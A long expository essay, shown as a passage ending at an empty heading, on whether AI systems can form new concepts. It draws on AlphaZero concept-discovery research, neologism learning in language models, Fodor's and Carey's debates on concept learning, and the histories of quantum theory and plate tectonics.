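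A chess network may use concepts that people don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that, because the deeper layers might discard information that the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

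Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to another player, human or machine, to help solve a problem. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal representation, and that a chess position shows more of the concept the further its representation lies in that direction.

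To find the directions, they used the way AlphaZero plans. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line of play with inferior lines from the same search. If z⁺ₜ is the list of internal numbers at step *t* of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of an inferior one, they looked for a list of weights *v* such that

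*v* · z⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

The dot means multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the network described a position with only three numbers, and the preferred line gave (4, 7, 2) and then (5, 8, 1), while the inferior line gave (6, 3, 2) and then (2, 5, 3). Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times, so the weights (0, 1, 0) pick out whatever that number measures. The real network has thousands of numbers per layer, and the method favours weights that are mostly zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

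This procedure needs no human labels, but many of the directions it finds are familiar concepts or apply to just one position. The researchers therefore narrowed the search in several ways. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 60 per cent against the other. A concept that explains such a disagreement is probably complex, because AlphaZero is likely to have learned it late.

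They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of examples as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

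The researchers then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the internal numbers. In the two layers they studied, AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions: 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

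One surviving concept involves a bishop move that looks like a waste of time. In the example position, a grandmaster moved the bishop directly to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could advance and drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. But the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

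### Four grandmasters learn from the program

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those puzzles. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

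| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

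Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because the sample was tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. They acknowledge that the exercise may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with people whose job already involves looking for unusual ideas, but they can't rule it out. They compared the computer student with one trained on random positions but made no similar comparison for the grandmasters. The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is therefore weaker than the evidence that the program has them.

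The novelty test shows only that human games contain less of a concept, and a strong player might still know an idea that seldom comes up in play. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction that uses few of the network's numbers. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they warn that their descriptions may miss much of it.

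As far as anyone can describe them, AlphaZero's concepts combine known ideas in unfamiliar ways. Players have always tried to provoke weaknesses and have sometimes sacrificed queens. On Thagard's scale of conceptual change, the concepts are mild additions, because pieces, squares and checkmate are the same as before. Still, the study contradicts the claim that a system with a fixed set of answers can't develop new concepts, since AlphaZero has 4,672 possible outputs and developed concepts good enough to surprise world champions.

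### New words for what machines have learned

The grandmasters learned from examples because there were no words for what AlphaZero was doing. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. Kim had also worked on the chess study. The three expect machines and people to categorize the world differently, even where their categories look alike. For example, if researchers find a feature in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative, they should give it a new name, because calling it "sentiment" would encourage people to assume it matches the human idea.

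Hewitt and his co-authors defend coining new words against the objection that people can always describe an unfamiliar concept at length with existing ones. They reply that a long description is hard to reuse. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses but would find it much harder to talk about houseboats and courthouses. People must also be able to understand a new word, which is one reason the chess study worked with world champions.

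In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained the model on requests such as "How do I get promoted?", each followed by an instruction to give the kind of answer the new word stood for and paired with a one-sentence reply. Training adjusted only the new word's numbers, until the model was likely to give such replies.

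Gemma normally answered the test questions in about 43 sentences, and the new word reduced this to about 2. The researchers did the same for six other simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

They could also ask the model what a new word meant. When they asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". No English speaker would use "lack" to mean "brief", but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a larger Google model, shared this association, and its median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

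In most of these tests, people chose the concept and then taught it to the model. Naming a concept that only the machine has is harder. The closest attempt was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a property with no simple description in English. The method also shows again that an output space reveals little about concepts. Gemma could take the new words as input but couldn't output them, because the researchers had left its list of possible outputs unchanged, so it could only explain them using existing words.

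### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

An output space is fixed only in some systems, and an internal representation changes during training. The hypothesis space, the set of rules or theories that a learner can represent, looks more firmly fixed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that no learner can ever get beyond it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. Its core is short:

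1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against examples.
2. A learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts that it already has.
3. A learner can therefore never acquire a concept that its starting concepts couldn't express.

Suppose a learner has to work out what a "dax" is. A small blue circle is a dax, a large red square is a dax, and a large blue square is not. After a few more examples, the learner decides that a dax is anything small or red. But to form that hypothesis, the learner must already have been able to think "small or red". On Fodor's view, the examples changed the learner's beliefs about which things are daxes but did not supply a new concept.

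The same reasoning applies to neural networks. The design of AlphaZero's network determines which calculations it could carry out, and training sets the adjustable numbers that determine which one it does carry out. In this sense, the idea behind the bishop move was in AlphaZero's hypothesis space before it had played a game.

In 1981 Fodor added that hardly any everyday concept can be defined in terms of simpler ones. He argued that if people can't build "carburettor" out of other concepts, and can't learn it as a new basic one, it must be innate. He admitted he was not convinced of this himself. In 2008 he denied that people can learn even compound concepts such as "green or triangular".

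If the argument is sound, it applies to human scientists as much as to machines. Either Pasteur's mind could express the idea of a disease-causing microbe before he studied microbes, or he didn't get the idea by learning. The argument therefore can't show that people have an ability that machines lack. Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them. He suggested that experience first produces a rough stereotype, which a purely physical process in the brain then turns into a concept. But he said very little about how that process works, and gave no reason why a machine couldn't have a similar one.

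### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard University, rejects the first two steps. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she points out that animals learn many things without testing hypotheses. An animal that becomes ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food afterwards, without comparing theories about what made it ill. This refutes the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing, but a food aversion is not much like a scientific concept.

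Carey's main example in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) is counting. According to her, infants can track a few individual objects and roughly compare larger amounts, but have no exact concept of seven. Children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" before they know what most of the words mean. They then connect the first few words with sets of one, two and three things. Finally, they notice that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more thing to the set, which gives "seven" and every later number word an exact meaning.

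Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The learner first acquires a set of symbols that are related to one another but otherwise have almost no meaning, and learns what they mean afterwards. Teaching notes from the University of Warwick quote a passage from her book in which students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" this way, much as Kuhn described. Carey thinks such changes have also occurred in the history of science, for example in concepts of heat and electromagnetism.

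Other researchers doubt that bootstrapping escapes Fodor's argument. *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination* (Spelke, 2011) questions whether children get their number concepts this way. The philosopher Georges Rey replied that a child who ends up with the concept "seven" must have had the potential for it all along, and that bootstrapping only makes it available for use. Carey accepts this but calls it empty, because it is true of everything anyone learns. Rule and Piantadosi object that the child has to find the right parallel among many possible ones, and Carey doesn't say what determines which parallels a child can consider. If something fixes that set in advance, the child is still searching a fixed space, though a larger one.

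If Carey is right, however, the kind of system matters. She thinks bootstrapping needs external symbols, such as words or mathematical notation, that a learner can pick up before understanding them. Language models have a vast number of these, while AlphaZero has only the board and its moves. A narrow system could also create its own symbols, as the programs that invent predicates do, but somebody would have to build that ability into it.

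### A language that can already express everything

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't extend what an ideal mind can express, but they deny that this matters. Some very simple systems can carry out every possible computation. One, Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares. At each step, eight rules determine every square's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting row, these rules can run any computer program, so adding more would not allow the system to compute anything new.

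They think the human mind is universal in this sense, since people can understand and reason about such systems. If thinking is computation and concepts are part of it, people could express every possible concept from the start, including quantum mechanics, just as a general-purpose programming language can. Fodor's conclusion is then true but harmless, because every possible concept is already in the hypothesis space and the difficulty is finding the right one.

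Rule and Piantadosi measure that difficulty by the information a learner still needs. They compare two word processors. The first has an ordinary keyboard, so it can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, but only if the user supplies about 587,000 bits of information by typing the whole book. The second also has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. There are 19! ways to press each button once, so the user has to supply only

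log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits

to put the chapters in order. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts, but the second already contains nearly all of this one. Rule and Piantadosi define how far a learner possesses a concept as the information in the concept minus the information that the learner still has to get from outside. Learning can increase this amount even when the hypothesis space stays the same.

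Existing concepts can also make a new one harder to find. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people are biased towards Newton's picture of space and time, so learning relativity may take them more information than writing it down would. A program without that bias might have an advantage.

Intermediate concepts matter so much because they can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a concept takes 100 bits, or 100 yes-or-no choices, to specify. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidates, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if the concept consists of two 50-bit parts, and the computer can test the first part separately, the whole search takes at most 26 days.

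Naming the parts also helps a learner with a limited memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't express an idea that needs six. If it gives one name to the first three symbols and another to the last three, it can express the idea by combining the two names. People and computers are limited in this way, so naming parts lets them learn concepts they previously couldn't express. Fodor, however, reached his conclusion by considering minds with unlimited resources.

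This reply does not apply to every machine. Rule and Piantadosi mention the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that learns to navigate by watching the night sky. No amount of information would allow its star-learning mechanism to acquire the concept of a carburettor. Many narrow systems are like this. AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and produces a move and an estimate of who will win, so it could not represent the theory of relativity however long it trained. BACON was less restricted, but it could write only certain kinds of equation. The barrier depends on the language in which a system can state its theories, so a program that studied a single field but wrote its theories in a general-purpose programming language would not face it.

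### Winning in chess and in science

The 26-day search for a 100-bit concept worked only because the computer could check whether it had found the first part. Checking is easy in chess because the rules score every finished game as +1, 0 or −1. AlphaZero learned from 44 million such games in nine hours.

In chess, the result of a game is scored the same way however much the player's ideas change. AlphaZero's sacrifice of a queen for a knight and a bishop was a blunder by the traditional count, which values the queen at nine points and the other two pieces together at six. That count is only a rough guide to who will win, and AlphaZero could ignore it because it learned from the results of games. In image recognition and translation, the score comes from labels or translations that people have supplied, so a translation system may score lower for choosing a better word than the human translator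 did.

In science, a new theory can change what counts as success. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz objected to Newton's theory of gravity because it gave no mechanism by which the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space. They expected physics to explain motion by one thing pushing another. Newton's theory never met that standard, but it predicted the planets' movements so well that later physicists stopped insisting on such an explanation. Two centuries later, general relativity explained how gravity acts, although not by one thing pushing another.

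This difference from chess is real, but it applies to less of science than the original argument did. Scientists can check a predicted protein shape or a weather forecast against measurements, and that standard stays the same when the prediction method changes. Even a revolutionary theory usually has to pass some of the old tests, as Einstein's did with the orbit of Mercury. The difficulty arises when supporters of two theories disagree about which tests matter. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well but provided no mechanism, so a program would have accepted or rejected it depending on which of the two it scored.

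## How quanta and plate tectonics entered science

Quanta and tectonic plates are the standard examples of concepts that scientists could not have found by searching among the old ones. They would support the idea of a barrier between scientific discovery and tasks like chess if each came to one person in a single leap. But if people reached them through a series of small steps that they could check along the way, later storytellers may have added the leap.

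### The glow of a hot cavity

Anything hot gives off radiation, some of it visible as light. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff showed that inside a closed cavity at a steady temperature, the mixture of wavelengths does not depend on the material of the walls. A single formula therefore had to give the energy at each frequency and temperature. The search for it led to quanta in these steps:

| Date | Step | What was new |
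|---|---|---|
| 1895–1898 | Berlin physicists build a heated cavity with a small hole, and better detectors | Instruments |
| Summer 1900 | Rubens and Kurlbaum measure very long wavelengths | Data |
| October 1900 | Planck finds a formula that fits | An equation |
| December 1900 | Planck derives it by counting "energy elements" | A constant of nature and a term, with borrowed mathematics |
| 1905 | Einstein proposes that light itself consists of quanta | Ontology |
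| 1906 | Einstein and Ehrenfest show that Planck's formula conflicts with classical physics | The meaning of an existing equation |
| 1907 | Einstein applies the formula to heat in solids | A second field of application |
| 1911 | Ehrenfest separates several ideas that physicists had confused | Distinctions between concepts |

The measurements began with an industrial problem. *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000) describes how the German gas industry, then competing with electric lighting for customers, asked the national measurement institute in Berlin in 1888 for a reliable standard of brightness. For an absolute standard, the institute's physicists wanted a source whose glow depended only on its temperature. Others had tried metal plates blackened with soot. In 1895 Otto Lummer and Wilhelm Wien proposed a heated cavity with a small hole, which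 Kirchhoff had more or less described in his original paper. Lummer later found it curious that such a tiny step had taken nearly 40 years.

By 1898 the institute had a cavity that reached about 1,500°C. Its most sensitive detectors, made of thin platinum strips, could register a temperature change of a ten-millionth of a degree. Wien had proposed a formula that fitted most of the available measurements, and Max Planck, a theoretical physicist in Berlin, had derived it from electromagnetism and thermodynamics.

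Then Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured the intensity of radiation at wavelengths of around 50 micrometres, a hundred times longer than those of green light. They isolated these wavelengths by reflecting the radiation repeatedly off crystals such as rock salt, which reflect strongly only in a narrow band. The measured intensity kept rising in proportion to the temperature, while in Wien's formula it levelled off.

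### A formula from two limits

Rubens and his wife visited Planck on Sunday 7 October 1900, and Rubens told him about the results. Planck worked out a new formula that evening and sent it to Rubens on a postcard. A day or two later Rubens came back to report that it fitted perfectly.

Planck had pictured the cavity as containing resonators, simple electrical oscillators that each absorb and emit at one frequency. In his Nobel lecture, Planck (1920), in *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, explained that he had looked at how a resonator's entropy *S*, a measure of disorder, depended on its energy *U*. The important quantity was

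*R* = 1 / (d²*S*/d*U*²)

Wien's formula implied that *R* was proportional to *U*, which worked at low energies. The new measurements implied that it was proportional to *U*² at high energies. Planck added the two terms, so that each dominated at the energies where it had worked. In thermodynamics, d*S*/d*U* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, so he could work back from *R* to a formula for the radiation.

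A program like BACON might well have found that sum if someone had given it a column of values for *R*. But no one else was looking at *R*. Planck (1943), in *The history of the discovery of the physical quantum of action*, recalled that his colleagues were all trying to express the radiation's intensity as a function of temperature. He looked at entropy because he had studied it since his doctoral dissertation of 1879, which by his own account made no impression on anyone. This supports Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's objection to BACON that choosing the quantities is a large part of discovery. Even so, Planck had specialised in entropy for 20 years, so choosing it was hardly a leap.

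### Counting energy elements

Planck now had a formula that fitted the data but no theory to explain it. Planck (1900), *On the Theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum*, read to the German Physical Society on 14 December, derived the formula by a method that Ludwig Boltzmann had used for gases in 1877. Boltzmann divided a gas's energy into small equal elements and counted the ways of distributing them among its molecules. The more ways a state can be produced, the more probable it is and the higher its entropy.

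Planck distributed *P* energy elements among *N* resonators. The number of ways to do this is

*W* = (*N* + *P* − 1)! / ((*N* − 1)! *P*!)

With two resonators and three elements there are four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. Planck's own example had 10 resonators and 100 elements, which allow about 4.3 trillion. He set the entropy equal to *k* ln *W*, where *k* is a constant. If each element has energy ε, the average energy of a resonator comes out as

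*U* = ε / (e^(ε/*kT*) − 1)

Boltzmann had let his elements shrink to nothing at the end of the calculation, because they were only an aid to counting. If ε shrinks to nothing here, *U* becomes *kT*, the value that classical physics gives for every resonator whatever its frequency. That would have been wrong for visible light, and would have implied an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies. Planck instead had to keep the elements at a fixed size. An accepted law of Wien's, about how the spectrum shifts with temperature, required that size to be proportional to the frequency ν, so he set

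ε = *h*ν

and calculated the new constant *h* from the Berlin measurements. His value was within about 1 per cent of the modern one.

The size of the elements matters a great deal at some wavelengths and very little at others. At 1,500 K, the average energies are:

| Wavelength | *h*ν/*kT* | Planck's formula | Wien's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nanometres (green light) | 19.2 | 0.00000009 *kT* | Almost exactly the same |
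| 50 micrometres (far infrared) | 0.19 | 0.91 *kT* | 0.16 *kT* |

For green light, a resonator's average energy is about a ten-millionth of the classical *kT* because, in modern terms, it can only absorb energy in amounts 19 times *kT*, and it rarely does. In the far infrared, these amounts are small compared with *kT*, so the classical value is nearly right. At 500 nanometres, Planck's and Wien's formulas differ by about one part in 200 million. No instrument of 1900 could have detected that difference, and nothing in the data would have led a program trained only on visible light to replace Wien's formula.

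Planck also used *k* to calculate the charge of the electron, and got 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The direct estimates he cited were 1.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A few years later Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger measured it as 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰. Planck's theory of radiation from glowing cavities did not include electrons, so its prediction of their charge was better evidence for it than its fit to the radiation data it was based on.

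### What Planck meant

Physics textbooks usually say that Planck discovered in 1900 that energy comes in indivisible amounts. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn argued that Planck had no such idea at the time. On Kuhn's reading, Planck divided the range of energies into bands, much as a statistician groups people by height in five-centimetre bands, without assuming that the values in between were impossible.

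Potters sets out Kuhn's reasons in *Opening up HPS-debates*. Planck was building on his earlier theory and gave no sign that its nature had changed. That theory relied on Maxwell's equations, in which a resonator's energy varies smoothly. He also seems to have thought that counting separate amounts was just a quicker way of counting ranges, as it was for Boltzmann. Planck's December lecture supports Kuhn, because he said that if dividing the total energy by ε did not give a whole number, one should take a whole number nearby. This rounding would be unnecessary if every resonator held only whole elements, since the total would already be a whole number of them.

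Martin Klein, a historian of early quantum theory, disagreed, arguing that the quanta were in Planck's theory whether or not Planck emphasised them, because the derivation required separate energy levels. Nauenberg (2016) also credits Planck with the idea of discrete energy, but traces it directly to Boltzmann's 1877 paper. The historian Olivier Darrigol, writing in the collection by Büttner and colleagues, sees a flaw in Kuhn's case. If Planck had followed Boltzmann faithfully, the size of the energy elements would have dropped out and he would have ended up with *kT*. Darrigol's explanation, shared by Allan Needell, is that Planck deliberately left open what happened inside a resonator. But he still agrees with Kuhn that in 1900 Planck did not mean to restrict a resonator's energy to certain values.

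Fire destroyed most of Planck's manuscripts during the Second World War, so historians rely on his publications and later recollections. Kuhn's main point is probably right, given the sentence about rounding. If so, Planck had the right formula, the right constant and a working derivation before anyone had the concept of quanta. Someone who judged machines by Wolf's standard could have dismissed this work as an excellent fit to existing data, explained with a method borrowed from gas theory.

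### How the energy element became a quantum

Einstein (1905) proposed that light itself consists of energy quanta, each at a particular place, which matter can absorb or emit only as wholes. His main argument also borrowed from gas theory. If *n* molecules move independently in a box of volume *v*₀, the chance of finding them all in a part of volume *v* is

(*v*/*v*₀)ⁿ

Using Wien's formula, which is accurate at high frequencies, Einstein calculated how the entropy of light depends on volume. He then turned the entropy into a probability with Boltzmann's rule. For light of frequency ν and total energy *E* he got, in modern symbols,

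(*v*/*v*₀)^(*E*/*h*ν)

The light therefore behaves like *E*/*h*ν independent particles, each with energy *h*ν.

Historians still argue about whether this reasoning is valid. *Between equilibrium and fluctuation* (Pérez and Gil, 2026) discusses F. E. Irons's objection that it is circular, because Einstein assumed that all the light in a box could gather by chance in one corner, as molecules can, when nobody knew whether it could. Pérez and Gil share some of these doubts, and point out that Einstein called the argument "heuristic", an aid to discovery. He also had other evidence. When light knocks electrons out of metal, their energy depends on the colour of the light and not on its brightness, as it should if each electron absorbs one quantum.

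Einstein's step comes closest to the romantic picture. Planck had applied his elements to the resonators, but Einstein applied the idea to light, which almost every physicist took to be a continuous wave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he told a friend that the paper was "very revolutionary". On Kuhn's later account of classification, waves and particles were separate kinds, like dogs and cats, so something that was both required a new classification.

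Even so, the idea had developed over several years. In letters to his fiancée Mileva Marić in 1901, Einstein was already trying out connections between Planck's resonators, the heat in solids and the effect of light on metals. Büttner and colleagues say that he freely changed or dropped these ideas because nothing yet forced him to choose between them and classical physics. He found the conflict by combining the theory of gases with the theory of radiation. He imagined a cavity that held gas, resonators and radiation at one temperature. According to the theory of gases, collisions should give every resonator an average energy of *kT*, but in Planck's formula a resonator's energy depends on its frequency. In 1906 Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist who had studied under Boltzmann, independently concluded that Planck's formula required quanta of energy, and Kuhn dated the revolution to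 that year.

In 1907 Einstein applied Planck's formula for resonators to the vibrating atoms of a solid. In classical physics, every solid should need the same amount of heat per atom to warm by one degree, but diamond at room temperature needs far less. The formula explained why, because diamond's atoms vibrate so fast that most of them cannot take up even one quantum. Since the formula now accounted for two unrelated phenomena, it was much harder to treat the quantum as a peculiarity of glowing cavities.

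Physicists still disagreed about what the quantum was. *Paul Ehrenfest on the Necessity of Quanta (1911)* (2004), a study of Ehrenfest's notebooks, letters and publications, credits him with clarifying how Planck's hypothesis differed from Einstein's. He helped to separate the ideas that energy changes in jumps, that it can take only certain values, and that light consists of particles. Most readers missed these distinctions at the time. But at a conference in Brussels in the autumn of 1911, leading physicists accepted that Planck's formula required at least some revision of classical physics. Kuhn, quoted by Taber in *The Indiscrete Quantum*, relates that Henri Poincaré presented a proof that discontinuity was unavoidable within a month of returning home from the meeting.

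Planck's own language also changed. Kuhn wrote, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019), that before 1907 Planck's "energy element" was a mental subdivision of a continuous range. But in *A new radiation hypothesis* (1911), Planck told the same society that his theory of ten years earlier had rested on "finite, indivisible energy quanta". The equation was the same as in 1900, but he now read the new concept back into it.

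### From drifting continents to a spreading seafloor

The history of plate tectonics covers more than 50 years and involves many more people.

| Date | Step | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Wegener proposes that continents drift | Ontology |
| 1950s | Ships survey the ocean floor | Instruments and data |
| 1960–1962 | Hess proposes that the seafloor spreads | Ontology |
| 1963 | Vine, Matthews and Morley explain the magnetic stripes | A link between existing ideas |
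| 1965 | Wilson describes transform faults | A term and a prediction |
| 1967 | Sykes tests the prediction with earthquakes | Data |
| 1967–1968 | McKenzie, Parker, Morgan and Le Pichon work out the motion of rigid plates | Ontology, with old mathematics |

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, noticed that South America would fit well against Africa. He found matching fossils and rock formations on the two sides of the Atlantic, and proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass. Other geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener thought the continents pushed through the ocean floor, but the forces he suggested were far too weak. He also relied on measurements that put Greenland's westward movement at many metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. Lateral Magazine's *Faultlines in geology* adds that many geologists did not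 want to accept the idea from an outsider. The historian Naomi Oreskes blames the stalemate of the 1920s on a lack of support among American scientists.

After the Second World War, ships collected the first detailed data on the ocean floor, using echo sounders and towed magnetometers that had helped navies find submarines. Marie Tharp, mapping the soundings at Columbia University, found a deep valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. Other surveys showed that heat was escaping from the ridges and the seafloor had surprisingly little sediment. No one had dredged up a fossil from before the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs.

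Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, had mapped part of the Pacific floor with a navy ship's echo sounder during the war. He suggested that hot rock rises at the ridges and forms new seafloor, which moves away on both sides and sinks back into the Earth at the deep ocean trenches. The ocean floor would then be young everywhere, and the continents would travel with it rather than having to plough through it. Hess called his paper "an essay in geopoetry" and was wrong about what the ocean crust is made of, but his proposal removed the main objection to Wegener's.

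Magnetic surveys off the west coast of North America had meanwhile found long stripes of seafloor whose magnetism was alternately stronger and weaker than average. A map of the stripes appeared in 1961 without a convincing explanation. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge published an explanation in 1963, and the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had thought of it independently. Cooling lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If new seafloor keeps forming at a ridge, each reversal should leave a pair of boundaries, one on each side, that move outwards. Two journals rejected Morley's paper, and a reviewer for one of them thought that such speculation belonged at a cocktail party.

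Geologists could date the reversals from lava on land, so the stripes also gave the speed of spreading. The last full reversal was about 0.78 million years ago. If its boundary lies 20 kilometres from the ridge, the seafloor on that side has moved at

20 km / 0.78 million years ≈ 2.6 cm a year

and the two sides are separating at about twice that rate. This would only restate the distance in other units if there were just one reversal. But an earlier one occurred 2.58 million years ago, and at a steady speed its boundary should lie about 66 kilometres out. Each further reversal is another test. In 1966 a survey across a ridge in the South Pacific found a pattern so symmetrical that one half was nearly the mirror image of the other, and many doubters changed their minds.

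### Faults that slip the wrong way

The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson proposed a separate test in 1965. Ocean ridges are broken in many places, with a fault connecting the offset sections. Suppose a ridge runs from north to south, and its northern section lies 100 kilometres west of its southern one. Geologists would normally have assumed that the fault had carried the northern side west. But if the seafloor is spreading, the floor between the two sections is moving east on the north side of the fault, away from the northern ridge, and west on the south side, away from the southern ridge. The fault should therefore slip in the opposite direction. Earthquakes should be concentrated between the two ridge sections, because beyond them both sides of the fault are moving the same way.

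Wilson called these transform faults. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes checked the prediction using records from a seismograph network that the United States had set up partly to detect nuclear tests. In all ten earthquakes he analysed on such faults, the rocks had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted.

The final step used a theorem that Leonhard Euler had proved in the 18th century. Any movement of a rigid piece over the surface of a sphere is equivalent to a rotation about an axis through the centre. If a piece of the Earth's surface turns at a rate ω, its speed at an angle θ from the axis is

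speed = ω × (radius of the Earth) × sin θ

A piece that turns by half a degree every million years moves at 5.6 centimetres a year where θ is 90 degrees and 2.8 where θ is 30 degrees. The directions of the transform faults are enough to locate the axis, and the magnetic stripes then show whether the speeds fit the formula. Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker applied this method to the North Pacific in 1967, and Jason Morgan independently applied it to the whole Earth. In 1968 Xavier Le Pichon, who had argued against seafloor spreading in his doctoral thesis two years earlier, calculated the motions of six large plates.

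Plate tectonics introduced a new kind of object, the plate. Wegener's moving objects were continents, whereas a plate can carry a continent and half an ocean, and its edges often lie far from any coast. This change is in the middle of Thagard's scale of conceptual change because it mainly added a new kind of object and new relations between parts and wholes, with continents becoming parts of plates. Continents, oceans and earthquakes kept their names and most of their other properties.

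### The dispute over Kuhn's model

Some of the geologists who took part in the change, including Wilson, called it a revolution and cited Kuhn. Le Pichon (2013) also uses the word in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences*. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a survey of the debate, reports that historians, philosophers and sociologists have been much less united on this.

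The best evidence for a Kuhnian revolution is how quickly opinion changed. *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology* says geologists came to accept continental drift almost overnight in the mid-1960s, after treating Wegener with contempt. But Frankel (1978), in *The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences*, accepts that there was a revolution and denies that it was Kuhn's kind. It could fit Kuhn's model if geology had no paradigm before the 1960s, and its rival schools solved no problems and only argued about how to begin. That is hard to believe, because geologists had already worked out the order of the rocks and were finding oil. It is also hard to find a crisis. Most geologists in 1955 were not losing confidence in fixed continents, and the ocean surveys that later changed their minds had barely started.

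The history of quanta raises the same difficulty. Klein (1961) pointed out that physicists before 1900 saw no crisis over cavity radiation, because nobody had worked out what classical physics implied about it. Büttner and colleagues conclude that the crisis came after the new idea, as Einstein and others connected Planck's formula to more and more of physics. Kuhn thought his history of the quantum fitted his general model, but his critics had reason to doubt it.

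Potters defends Kuhn by reading "paradigm" as a piece of successful work that others adapt, instead of a set of beliefs. On this reading, Boltzmann's treatment of gases was a paradigm for Planck, who extended it to radiation. Planck's work then fits Kuhn's account better, but the start of the quantum revolution also looks like what Kuhn called normal science.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the invention of a concept and its acceptance as one event. Geologists came to accept within a few years that continents move, but the concepts behind that idea had taken half a century to develop. A sudden change of opinion is therefore weak evidence that anyone invented the concepts suddenly, and the argument about machines depends on how people invent concepts.

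### Small steps and changed meanings

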